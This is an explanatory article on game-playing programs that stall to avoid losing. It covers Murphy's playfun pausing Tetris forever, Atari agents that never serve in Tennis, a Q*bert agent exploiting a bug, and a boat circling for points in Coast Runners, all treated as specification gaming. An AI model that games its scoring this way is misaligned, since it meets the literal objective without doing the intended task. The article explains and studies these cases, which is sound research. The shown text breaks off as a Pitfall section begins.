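# Pausing and stalling by game-playing agents to avoid losing

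## How a game ends for a learning program, and what counts as stalling

In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Tom Murphy (2013) described a program that plays Nintendo games. At Tetris, it stacked its pieces badly and completed no lines. When it was one piece away from losing, it paused the game and left it paused, which kept it from losing.

Pausing to avoid losing is a form of stalling, which means postponing the end of a game without making progress in it. Researchers have reported stalling and similar behaviour in Atari games, board games and strategy games, by programs that work in quite different ways. Most of the terms used to discuss this behaviour come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

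### A game with a pause button

In an invented bat-and-ball game, the player has one ball left and presses one of two buttons at each step. "Play" serves the ball, and the game ends when the player either returns it and wins, for a reward of +1, or misses it and loses, for a reward of −1. "Pause" freezes the game for one step and gives a reward of 0, after which the player has the same choice again.

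The program that presses the buttons is the agent, and each press is an action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation; "always play" is a policy here, and so is "always pause". One run of the game from start to finish is an episode, and an agent in training goes through a great many of them, adjusting its policy as the rewards come in. The quantity it learns to make large is the return, the total reward from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

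G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Every reward after the game ends is zero. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so an agent does better by reaching it sooner. The discount factor can also be read as a survival rate, where 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

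Suppose the agent hits the ball back with probability q. Playing at once then has an expected return of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1. Pausing at every step has a return of 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + … = 0 for any discount factor γ. An agent that hits back 70% of balls should therefore play, since its expected return is +0.4, while one that hits back 30% should pause, since playing has an expected return of −0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the weaker agent pauses for ten steps and then serves, its expected return is 0.99¹⁰ × (−0.4), or about −0.36, which is better than serving immediately but worse than never serving.

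The same comparison applies in longer games. Let V be the expected return if the agent plays on as well as it can. If pausing carries no penalty and can last forever, it is the best choice exactly when V is below zero. V can be positive even when defeat is certain. If the agent is bound to lose after five more steps but earns 0.3 points per step, playing on returns 5 × 0.3 − 1 = +0.5 without discounting, so the agent should play on and lose. At 0.1 points per step, the return is −0.5, so it should pause.

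V also depends on how well the agent plays. The same position may be worth +0.4 to a skilled agent and −0.4 to a beginner, so an agent may stall early in training in a position that it would play out after more practice. If it always pauses, it never gets that practice.

### When the clock runs out

Experimenters cannot wait forever, so most set a time cap, a number of steps after which the software cuts the episode off even if the game is not over. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call this truncation in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, and distinguish it sharply from termination, the end of an episode under the game's own rules. After termination no more reward is available, so a learning algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero. After truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, so the algorithm should estimate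 how much more it could have expected from the last situation.

Whether the end of a game counts as termination or only as a cut-off changes what an agent learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the last lap terminates the episode, the car may cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the last lap is only a cut-off, the agent learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued.

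Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the point with a toy game called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe place, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of +1. Once in the trap, it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the first penalty. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot time the jump, so its best policy is to stay in the safe place throughout.

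In the pause game, whether pausing is better than playing depends on what the agent receives at the cap. In this example, the cap comes after 1,000 steps and the agent is the weak one, for which playing is worth −0.4.

If reaching the cap gives a reward of 0, as a draw might, pausing until time runs out is worth 0 and remains the best choice. If the experimenter scores an unfinished game as a loss, pausing to the cap is worth −1 without discounting, and the agent should serve. With γ = 0.99, however, a loss 1,000 steps away is worth only about −0.00004 at the start, so pausing is the better choice again. Treating the cap as an interruption doesn't remove the incentive to pause either, because the algorithm then fills in the estimated value of a paused game, which is 0 for an agent that would go on pausing. In a game where the cap freezes the score, running out the clock benefits the side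 that is ahead.

Rules for ending an episode have varied a good deal on Atari games, the most common test bed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the test bed, stopped episodes after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, and noted that a few games would never end without such a limit. Much later work allowed 30 minutes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) pointed out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro the agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is six times higher under the longer cap. The paper recommended dropping the cap and ending an episode only after five minutes without any reward. This rule ends a frozen game but not one in which the agent goes in circles collecting points. It also doesn't change the scores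 in the pause game, since an agent cut off after five minutes of doing nothing still scores 0.

### Four behaviours that look alike

Accounts of game-playing agents tend to run together four behaviours, all of which can end with an episode that reaches the cap.

An agent may freeze the game by taking or withholding an action, such as pressing pause in Tetris or never serving in Tennis. It then receives no further rewards or penalties, so it gains if playing on would have brought a negative total reward.

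An agent may also keep playing while avoiding the end of the game. In the Atari game Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent repeatedly collected a bonus that reappears whenever the player changes level, until time ran out. They saw similar behavior in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In the racing game Coast Runners, a well-known agent steers its boat in circles through the same green blocks, which give points, and does not finish the race. These agents avoid the end because they can keep collecting small rewards, and they would have reason to do so even if losing carried no penalty. A simpler example is a simulated walker that Pardo and colleagues trained without discounting and without information about the time. It stood in one place and collected the bonus for each step it remained upright.

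A third possibility is to prevent a loss from being recorded. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an agent for the Atari game Q\*bert that lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The agent collects the points for killing the enemy, and because of a bug it does not lose a life for its own fall. It can therefore die this way repeatedly, scoring each time, until it reaches the cap of 100,000 frames.

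Finally, an agent may be stuck and gain nothing from it. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the cap, a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console, sometimes locked BattleZone in a state where more than 20 hours of random button presses brought neither a reward nor an end to the game. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to launch the ball, and agents that had not learned this sat idle for long stretches. An idle Breakout agent looks just like a Tennis agent that will not serve, but it avoids no penalty by waiting, because a missed ball in Breakout loses no points. It only misses the chance to score. Telling an accidental stall from a profitable one therefore requires checking the rewards, because a video of the screen is not enough.

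### Three kinds of program

The cases also differ in how the program acquired its behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover it by trial and error. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each situation, and after every step moves the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed. In the pause game, suppose both estimates start at 0 and each update closes a tenth of the gap. If the agent serves once and misses, its estimate for "play" falls to −0.1 while its estimate for "pause" stays at 0. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will pause from then on. One unlucky first serve has this effect on the agent that returns 70% of balls as well as on the weak one.

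Exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, can lead the better player to stop pausing. In the simplest scheme that Kevin Murphy describes, the agent acts at random with a small probability, say 10%. With two buttons, it then presses "play" on about one paused step in twenty, and after enough serves its estimate climbs towards +0.4 and it stops pausing. The weak player's estimate settles near −0.4, so more exploration only reinforces its pausing. The available actions also matter. An Atari agent's 18 actions are joystick positions with or without the button, and none of them pauses the game, so the agent can freeze a game only by not doing something the game needs in order to continue.

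Evolutionary search selects among whole players. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the program copies a population of candidates, alters the copies at random and keeps those that do best on a fitness function, which scores each candidate automatically. If some candidates happen to pause and score 0 while the rest lose and score −1, the next generation descends from the ones that paused, even if none of them detected that its position was hopeless. Such a search produced the Q\*bert agent. In a case outside games, researchers evolving repairs for faulty software limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

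A search program tries out sequences of actions in a simulator of the game, scores the situations they lead to, and carries out the most promising sequence in the real game. It needs no training or evolution over generations. Tom Murphy's Tetris player works this way. Such a program can discover pausing without ever having lost a game, provided the loss falls within the stretch of play it simulates, which is often short. When Bellemare and colleagues had a program try every combination of actions in Atari games, with up to 100,000 simulated steps for each frame, its search reached about a third of a second ahead. Because the program finds a pause by comparing scores, the pause is good evidence about the scoring rule, but it is no evidence about how readily training would produce the same habit.

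### Specification gaming

Researchers usually classify these cases as specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies the term to an action if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. "Reward hacking" is a near synonym, which some authors reserve for the exploitation of a faulty reward during training and others apply more widely. A profitable freeze meets both conditions if the designer wanted the agent to play, as do the Bank Heist loop and the unrecorded deaths in Q\*bert. The agent locked in BattleZone fails the second condition because it scores nothing.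 Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification, including the choice of training environment as well as the reward, rather than in the learning algorithm. The weak player in the pause game fits that description, because it has found the best policy open to it. To make it play, the designer would have to change the rewards or remove the pause button.

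## The program that paused Tetris rather than lose

Murphy wanted one method that could play many games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console of the 1980s, without knowing their rules. The program therefore had no reward like the +1 and −1 of the pause game, and had to derive its own measure of doing well from a recording of a person playing. Both the measure and the recording mattered for the pause.

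The paper appeared on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science papers, but the program is real and its source code is public. It has two parts, learnfun and playfun. According to the abstract of Murphy's talk at the Strange Loop conference, the first watches a human play and deduces what winning is, and the second searches for the button presses that win the most.

### Deducing what winning is

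The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store the score, the player's position, the number of lives and many other values there. Murphy played each game briefly in an emulator and gave learnfun the button presses and the contents of memory at every frame, 60 times a second. The recording for Super Mario Bros. had about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute of play. Learnfun does not use the picture or the sound. Murphy designed it on the assumption that winning always means some value in memory goes up.

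A single byte is often too small to show progress. Suppose a game stores its score in two bytes, where the first counts 256s and the second counts the remainder. A score of 250 is then (0, 250) and a score of 260 is (1, 4), so the second byte falls from 250 to 4 although the score has risen. Learnfun handles this with lexicographic orderings, which work like alphabetical order. Each ordering is a list of memory locations, the most important first. To compare two moments in the game, the program compares their values at the first location, and the moment with the larger value ranks higher. If the values are equal, it moves to the next location. Since 1 is greater than 0, (1, 4) ranks above (0, 250). The same method ranks World 2-1 of Super Mario Bros. above World 1-4.

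To build an ordering, learnfun starts with an empty list and adds randomly chosen locations one at a time until none qualify. A location qualifies if the list, with it added, still never falls from one frame to the next, and if it breaks at least one tie left by the earlier locations. Because the choices are random and some orderings are useless, learnfun makes many: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from frames spaced evenly through it. The shorter stretches allow for values that usually rise but sometimes drop, such as Mario's position when he steps back from an obstacle.

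Learnfun also gives each ordering a weight. It lists the distinct values the ordering took during the recording, from lowest to highest, and measures how far up that list the game moved between the first frame and the last. An ordering that never falls and takes n distinct values has a weight of (n − 1)/n. If it tracks a score that changed only once, it has two values and a weight of 0.5. If it tracks a clock that advanced on each of 4,000 frames, its weight is 0.99975.

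The memory of an NES game contains several such clocks, including frame counters and a music cursor that marks how far the tune has played. They rise whether the player is doing well or badly. Learnfun cannot distinguish them from a score, and under its formula they are close to ideal objectives.

### Choosing ten frames at a time

Playfun uses the weighted orderings to decide which buttons to press. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a list of button presses for the next 50 to 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds of play. It then repeats the following cycle.

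1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. In the emulator, it tries each possible move followed by each of the 40 futures, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start.
3. It commits to the move with the best results and advances the real game by ten frames.
4. It throws out the five futures with the worst results, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, and adds random button presses to the end of any future that has become too short.

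With 40 possible moves, the program simulated 1,600 continuations in the second step for every sixth of a second of play. On a fast desktop computer, it took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

The program scores moves and futures differently. A move gets credit for continuations in which the orderings went up and isn't penalized for those that went badly, because the program controls its own buttons and doesn't have to follow them. A future's score is the sum of its good and bad results over all the moves. Murphy had earlier tried a more cautious rule, which judged a position by the worst of several random continuations. Under that rule, Mario jumped cleanly over enemies but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. Murphy notes that Mario can avoid danger for quite a long time by waiting at the beginning of the level until the clock runs out. Standing still scores well under a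 worst-case rule in any game where moving is risky, so Murphy also gave credit for the best continuations and later dropped the worst-case rule.

### How the program came to have a pause button

Playfun builds its 40 futures from what Murphy calls motifs, which are ten-frame pieces that learnfun cuts from the human recording. It uses motifs instead of arbitrary button presses because the controller's eight buttons give 256 combinations at every frame, and most of them are useless. Playfun chooses common motifs more often, so if the person often held right and jumped, the program does too.

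On the NES, the Start button leaves the title screen and, in most games, also pauses play. Learnfun begins processing the recording just after the first button press, so that press stays out of the motifs, but any later press of Start can become part of one. Bubble Bobble needs two presses of Start before play begins, so the second press became a motif. Tetris has several menu screens, and the program kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen, taking several seconds to begin a game. Murphy concluded from this that Start was among the Tetris motifs too.

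The program was unintentionally given the ability to pause because a person had needed the same button to get through the menus, and a motif doesn't record what its button presses were for.

### The Tetris run

Once the game began, the program played terribly. Murphy describes its placement of pieces as worse than random, and suggests that this was because Tetris gives a small number of points for each piece placed. The points come as soon as a piece lands, wherever it lands, so the program gained by dropping pieces quickly and had little reason to fit them together. As the screen filled up, it played a little more sensibly, probably because some of the simulated futures now reached the end of the game. By then it was too late to do much, and the program completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start to pause and left the game paused.

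An invented example shows how the scoring could lead the program to pause. One ordering follows the score and has a weight of 0.9, and the other follows a frame counter and has a weight of 1. A continuation is worth the total weight of the orderings that have gone up by the time it ends. The stack has reached the top, so the next piece will end the game and reset both the score and the frame counter to zero. Every continuation that plays on is therefore worth 0. If the frame counter keeps running during a pause, a continuation that stays paused is worth 1. Clearing a line and surviving would be worth 1.9, but is no longer possible.

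In the pause game, pausing was worth exactly 0, so it was the better choice only when playing on had a negative expected return. Here pausing earns a small reward, so it can be the better choice even though there is no penalty for losing.

Replacing bad futures would then tend to keep the game paused. A future that includes another press of Start resumes the game and loses it, so it scores poorly and the program is likely to discard it. The program keeps and copies futures without a Start press. It also keeps adding new random futures, some of which include a Start press, but in a lost position each of those leads to the same defeat.

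This account of the Tetris pause is partly inference. Murphy suggests that paused states probably look like modest progress because the music cursor is still advancing, but that comment is about Bubble Bobble. For Tetris, the paper graphs the learned objectives, some of which rise perfectly smoothly through the whole recording. Murphy takes these for frame counters but does not report whether they keep rising while Tetris is paused. If they stopped, a pause would score nothing and tie with a losing move. The program could still end up paused, because futures that resume the game would still do badly when the program adds up their good and bad results.

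Readers noticed the problem with the counters soon after the paper came out. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a 2013 thread on a forum for people who make computer-assisted game recordings, Patashu suggested that the program could detect values that go up no matter what it does and gradually reduce their weight. But Patashu added that a counter that always rises during play might stop while the character is dying, which would make it useful, and that a short recording may contain no deaths, so the program couldn't learn this from it. The same objection applies to pausing, because a clock that runs during both play and pauses but stops or resets at game over gives the program a reason to avoid game over without giving it a reason to prefer playing.

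### A thousand frames in Bubble Bobble

The same program played Bubble Bobble surprisingly well and got further than the human recording had. When it was in danger on its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or some 17 seconds. Unlike in Tetris, it then unpaused, and it killed three monsters in quick succession.

According to Murphy, the pause gave the search more time. While the monsters stand still, playfun continues its cycle every ten frames, discarding some futures and adding new ones. Over a thousand frames, or 100 cycles, the program would have discarded about 500 futures under the paper's settings and replaced some 700 more with altered copies of the best. Each surviving future also loses its first ten frames every cycle while the monsters stay where they are, so a jump that would have come too late may now come at the right moment. Eventually one future contained a press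 of Start followed by a sequence that worked.

The paper doesn't discuss why the program resumed Bubble Bobble but not Tetris. The likely reason is that the dinosaur could still escape, while the Tetris game was already lost. Given enough time, random search could find button presses that led out of trouble in Bubble Bobble. Killing monsters raises the score as well as the counters, so in the invented example it would earn 1.9, against 1 for staying paused. In Tetris, the stack was at the top and the next piece was about to end the game, so no sequence of buttons could do better than the pause, however long the search continued. If this is right, the program applied the same rule in both games, and it stayed paused in Tetris because it kept searching without finding a better option.

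This would also mean that a pause is not necessarily bad play. A person who pauses to think does something similar, and in Bubble Bobble the result was a better move. But during the first thousand frames, a viewer can't tell which kind of pause it is. Murphy stopped the Bubble Bobble run on level 5 because the program was pausing a lot and he had other games to try before the conference.

### Stalling without the Start button

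During development, the program also stalled without pausing. One of the motifs was to press nothing. After each move, playfun checks whether the game seems to be making progress, and if so it makes the motif it just used more likely in future. Waiting nearly always looked like progress because the frame counters and the music cursor went up. As the motif became more common, more of the futures consisted of waiting, and the step that replaces bad futures removed the alternatives. Murphy sometimes found that all 40 futures had turned into doing nothing.

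The remedy was to set upper and lower limits on the weight of any motif and to always include some completely random futures. This treats the takeover rather than its cause, because the counters still reward waiting. The episode is still some of the best evidence for Murphy's explanation of the pauses, because it shows that credit for the passing of time made the program idle in a case where Start played no part.

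The counters also affected how playfun revises its play. From time to time, the program goes back over its recent button presses and tries to improve them, and one of its methods is to cut stretches that contributed nothing. This method was the part of the program best suited to removing useless pauses, but the counters biased it towards keeping them. Murphy notes in a footnote that when an objective includes a frame counter or the music cursor, a shorter sequence always scores lower than an otherwise equivalent longer one.

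### How the story changed in retelling

The Tetris pause became widely known through lists of specification gaming. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Victoria Krakovna collected, reads in full: "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". The same list says the program used a bug to avoid losing at ice hockey. The Tetris entry is a fair description of what happened, but "to avoid losing" can be read as the program's instructions, and later accounts read it that way. The website Exile Lifestyle describes a bot that "was instructed to avoid losing". Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* says that Murphy used high scores to teach the program, and that it paused to prevent itself from ever losing.

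Murphy never told the program where the score was, though the score was probably part of some orderings, along with whatever else had gone up in the recording. The orderings can only represent numbers that are good to increase, so the program could not follow an opponent's health in a fighting game, where the player wins by lowering it. Murphy also set no penalty for losing, so a loss affected the program's choices only through the bytes that happened to change afterwards.

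The program's behaviour in other games, which it played with the same settings, shows that it had no general aversion to losing. In World 1-3 of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit. Murphy thinks this was the best future available, because lives were not part of the objective, dying set Mario back only one screen, and the other futures were probably getting nowhere. In Pac-Man, the program ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left on the first level, once none of its futures reached a dot. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted its early lives because dying was a quick way of getting to the corner.

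Playfun is a search program and had no training on Tetris before the run, though some accounts also say that it learned to pause, or present it as reinforcement learning. It does learn a little from experience, because it makes successful motifs more likely, which is how doing nothing took over.

### One run of one program

The paper covers seven games and reports pausing during play in two of them, Tetris and Bubble Bobble. Murphy tuned the settings on Super Mario Bros., then ran the program on each of the other games for the first time, with one short recording of each. The paper reports only one Tetris run, which is too little to estimate how often the program would pause with a recording of a different game or with different random choices.

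Murphy also did not report a comparison that isolates the cause, such as running Tetris again without the Start presses or without the frame counters in the objectives. Removing the Start presses would presumably have forced the program to lose. Removing the frame counters would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the pause depended on credit for passing time or the approach of game over was enough.

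The program more likely paused to avoid losing than by accident, though the evidence comes from only two games. In Tetris, it paused right before the piece that would have ended the game, and it stayed paused even though random futures would have offered further presses of Start. In Bubble Bobble, it paused when things looked bad and resumed when they looked better. An accident is still possible, because the program also pressed Start to no purpose in the Tetris menus. Murphy wrote in the August 2013 instructions for users, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, that a program which pauses a lot "probably has no idea what it's doing".

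The case shows that even a very simple system can freeze a game rather than lose. The freeze required a search covering about the next 13 seconds of play, a measure of success that rose with time or at least fell at game over, and a button that stopped the game. Nothing in the program represented its own survival, or even the fact that Tetris can be lost. The pause is therefore poor evidence that capable programs tend to resist being ended, and the program was too simple to provide any evidence against that idea.

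According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019), every game of Tetris ends with probability 1, because some sequences of pieces finish the game no matter how well the player places them. Good play can postpone the end for a very long time, but only stopping the game can prevent it. If a designer did tell a program never to lose at Tetris, pausing would be the only reliable solution.

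### Taking the pause button away

The simplest way to prevent the pause is to remove Start from the program's options. Murphy considered this but disliked it, because he wanted a method that needed no knowledge of the particular game and because the pauses in Bubble Bobble seemed to help. He instead proposed letting the program skip a turn, so that it could replace its futures without advancing the game. This would provide the extra search time without a pause, though in a lost position the program might keep skipping turns just as it had stayed paused.

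By August, the instructions on Ecosyste.ms described Start among the motifs as an annoyance in most games. They recommended, as an option, editing the recording so that Start appears only on a single frame at the beginning, and left users to decide whether that was cheating. A later version of the program on GitHub added a setting that skips the menus by copying the opening frames from the human recording. Its author thought this was "obviously cheating", since the program then never learns the menus. Even with these changes, Start may still appear, because playfun sometimes swaps buttons for their opposites when it alters a future. It treats Select and Start as opposites, so a recorded press of Select can turn into a pause.

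Gym Retro, a later library that turns old console games into environments for reinforcement learning, restricts the buttons an agent can press by default. Its *Python API* describes the default as having "invalid or not allowed actions filtered out", and an experimenter who wants every button has to select that option. The Farama Foundation's *Python API*, which documents Gym Retro's successor, gives the same default. Neither document lists the forbidden presses for each console, so they don't show whether Start is filtered out in a given game. Both tell users to allow all buttons when replaying a recording, because recordings can contain any press. A human recording can thus include buttons that an agent does not have, whereas Murphy's program got its buttons from the recording.

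The joystick actions for Atari games never included a pause, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments* explains that most games now offer a smaller set that leaves out actions with no effect. Many Tetris programs can't pause either, because their designers treat placing a piece in one of about 40 positions as a single action, so every action leads to the next piece.

Some newer tests for agents built on language models restrict the available actions, and others end a frozen game. In *GameWorld* (2026), an agent that plays Tetris through named actions can choose from eight, including "wait" but not "pause". *VideoGameBench* (2025) ends a run if the agent quits the game, puts it into a locked state, or leaves the screen completely unchanged for more than 100 steps. A paused game of Tetris would normally meet the last condition. The rule saves the experimenters money, as intended, but pausing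 is still no worse than losing unless the scoring makes it so.

The absence of further Tetris pauses is informative only for agents that could press pause. The nearest thing to a test is described in *I Built the First Purely Learned Frame-by-Frame Tetris AI*, by the blogger Stat Phantom, who trained reinforcement learning agents on NES Tetris with 18 button combinations, rewards for completed lines and a penalty for dying. This setup is close to that of the program that paused, provided that the agents could press Start. The agents developed several faults, and the best of them reached level 21 while one half of the system gave the other half impossible targets, but the post reports no pausing. It doesn't say whether the 18 combinations included Start, so the results may have no bearing on the question. If Start was included, the agents could have used it to escape the penalty but apparently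 did not.

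## Atari agents that do not serve in Tennis

In the Atari game Tennis, agents trained by reinforcement learning can avoid losing points by not serving, because play stops until the player serves. The program that paused Tetris avoided losing in a similar way, but it searched for its moves and had no training.

Most of these agents train in the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software passes the agent's joystick movements to the game and returns the screen image. It also reads the score, and the reward at each step is usually the change in score since the previous step. The environment was meant to measure general competence, so a single method had to learn dozens of games that its designers had not tuned it for. A special reward for Tennis would have gone against that aim, which may be why experimenters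 tolerated the stalling for so long.

Each point in Tennis is worth +1 to the player who wins it and −1 to the player who loses it. An agent that loses six games in a row without winning a point scores −24, because each of those games lasts four points. Bellemare and colleagues report the same average score for an agent that presses buttons at random.

### When holding the ball pays

The agent faces the same choice as in the pause game. If it wins a share p of the points it plays, its average reward is 2p − 1 per point, and its reward for not serving is 0, so not serving is better until p passes one half. An agent that wins 2% of points loses 0.96 per point on average, and one that wins 40% still loses 0.2. A set takes at least 24 points, so the second agent should expect to finish at −4.8 or worse.

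If an agent wins every point with the same probability p, its expected score is 2p − 1 times the expected number of points played, whatever rule it uses to stop. An agent with p below 0.5 therefore does best by playing no points, and serving until it is ahead and then holding the ball would lower its expected score. Suppose an agent with p = 0.4 stops after one point if it wins and after two if it loses the first. It finishes on +1 with probability 0.4, on 0 with probability 0.24 and on −2 with probability 0.36, for an average of −0.32. This equals the average number of points it plays, 1.6, times −0.2, the value of 2p − 1.

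If the serve changes hands after each game, as in ordinary tennis, the agent can stall only during its own service games. An agent that wins most points on its own serve and few on its opponent's would then have a reason to serve for a while and stop before the service game ends. The agent can stall from the start of a match, though. An agent that does nothing scores exactly 0.0, so the agent must have the first serve, and the Atari game must not serve for it.

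A score of 0 also looks good by the usual measure of success on Atari, which sets random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues list Tennis scores of −23.92 for random play and −8.3 for the human reference, a beginner. An agent that never serves therefore reaches 153% of the human level (23.92 ÷ 15.62). In the basketball game Double Dunk, where random play scores −18.14 and the human reference −16.4, a score of 0 is more than 1,000%. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the human reference with world records, partly because the human reference made it too easy to claim superhuman play, but they found no registered record for either game.

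### A stall that the designers foresaw

Bellemare and colleagues expected this problem in their 2012 paper, where the footnote explaining the time cap gives the example of an agent that does not serve in Tennis. The cap keeps a stalled game from wasting the experimenter's time, but it does not change the agent's incentive to stall.

They then trained five agents on each of 55 games. All five used SARSA, a method much like Q-learning, but each represented the screen or the console's memory differently. Each agent played 5,000 training episodes, and the experimenters repeated the whole procedure 30 times. They compared the results with those of very simple players, including one that repeated a single action throughout the game.

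In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, three of the 55 games, the simple player scored 0.0 and beat every learner. Bellemare and colleagues describe it as essentially refusing to play. These three were among the 50 games they drew at random, so they did not pick Tennis to illustrate the problem.

The learners took the option of doing nothing in only one of the three games, Tennis, where all five averaged between −0.1 and −0.2. They averaged between −13.1 and −23.2 at Double Dunk and lost thousands of points at Journey Escape, although they would have lost no points in either game by doing nothing.

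The scores of another type of simple player suggest why. These players repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random, much like a learner that has settled on doing nothing but still explores at the 5% rate used in these experiments. The best of them scored −0.3 at Tennis, −20.3 at Double Dunk and about −10,700 at Journey Escape. A few random actions apparently end the stall in Double Dunk and Journey Escape but not in Tennis, presumably because in those two games they start play and the agent cannot stop it again.

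This matters particularly for SARSA, which includes the agent's own random moves when it estimates what an action will lead to. An agent that moves at random 5% of the time would learn that doing nothing in Double Dunk leads to a score of around −20. Several of the learners scored higher by playing, so they may have missed the stall because exploration had made it worthless rather than because they were slow to discover it.

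### Tennis scores across algorithms

Later researchers ran other algorithms on Tennis, which gives a rough natural experiment because the scoring stays the same while the learning method and amount of training change. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) compared a newer version of SARSA with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Both trained for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, with games capped at five minutes and a 1% chance of a random action. Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN.

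The table shows the final scores, along with those for Double Dunk and for Pitfall, a game about collecting treasure in a jungle full of hazards.

| Player | Source | Tennis | Double Dunk | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Toromanoff and colleagues | −23.9 | −18.1 | −265.0 |
| Human beginner | Toromanoff and colleagues | −8.3 | −16.4 | 6,463.7 |
| Best single action | Bellemare and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
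| Best single action, 5% random | Bellemare and colleagues | −0.3 | −20.3 | – |
| SARSA, five versions | Bellemare and colleagues | −0.2 to −0.1 | −23.2 to −13.1 | – |
| SARSA, newer version | Machado and colleagues | −0.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |
| DQN | Machado and colleagues | −23.9 | −8.7 | −21.4 |
| Rainbow | Toromanoff and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Toromanoff and colleagues | −0.03 | 1.3 | −21.3 |
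| Breadth-first search | Bellemare and colleagues | −23.8 | −18.5 | – |
| UCT search | Bellemare and colleagues | 2.8 | 24.0 | – |

Nearly all the trained agents scored close to 0 at Tennis. The exception was DQN, which lost almost every point in all five runs and did no better after 200 million frames than after 10 million.

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall, with or without a time cap, because random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards. Machado and colleagues had made a similar observation about "many simpler agents". The DQN result shows that Toromanoff's claim is too broad if it covers every agent. DQN had the same incentive and exploration rate as SARSA, but it never learned to do nothing, which would have saved it nearly 24 points a game.

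Machado and colleagues don't explain this failure in detail. DQN may have had trouble connecting a lost point with the serve that began it. If the point lasts three seconds and the agent acts twelve times a second, it makes 36 decisions between the serve and the loss. The version of SARSA they used passes credit or blame directly back to recent actions, while DQN's update moves it back one decision at a time. None of these papers tests this explanation on Tennis. An agent has to learn to stall, and DQN probably hadn't, since it scored no better than random play.

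Rainbow's score of 0 at Double Dunk fits the earlier point about exploration. Rainbow explores through noise in its neural network that training can reduce, so it need not keep pressing random buttons. The experimenters also added randomness by making the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one, but this doesn't affect an agent that always does nothing. Both results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how reliably Rainbow finds the stall.

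### What a score near zero can hide

A score near 0 does not prove that an agent refused to serve. An agent that wins as many points as it loses would also average 0, and so would one that keeps a rally going until time runs out. Counting serves would distinguish these cases, but the papers report only scores.

Rainbow's results are most likely explained by a refusal to serve. Its average score over 100 episodes was exactly 0 after five minutes of play, after thirty, and with no overall limit. Points won and lost would have to cancel out exactly to produce this. Endless rallies could also produce it, but at one shot every two seconds, the players would have to exchange about 15,000 shots over 100 five-minute episodes without a miss. An agent with that much control could probably win some points.

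Rainbow-IQN's training history also suggests that it learned to avoid play. It was losing about three points per episode after 10 million frames and almost none after 50 million, and its score then stayed just below 0. If it had been learning to play tennis, its score should have kept rising past 0 as it began to win more than half the points.

The case is less clear for SARSA. The newer version chose a random action about 36 times in a five-minute episode, and half of the 18 joystick actions include the button, so it pressed the button by accident about 18 times. If one press were always enough to serve, and the agent then usually lost the point, it would lose far more than 0.1 points per episode. So the stall must involve more than not pressing the button. The agent may stand where a stray press does not start a point, or it may have learned enough to survive the occasional rally. Very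 little skill is necessary, since the player that repeated one action 95% of the time scored −0.3 with even more random presses. Bellemare and colleagues don't report which action it repeated.

### Standing still in Pitfall

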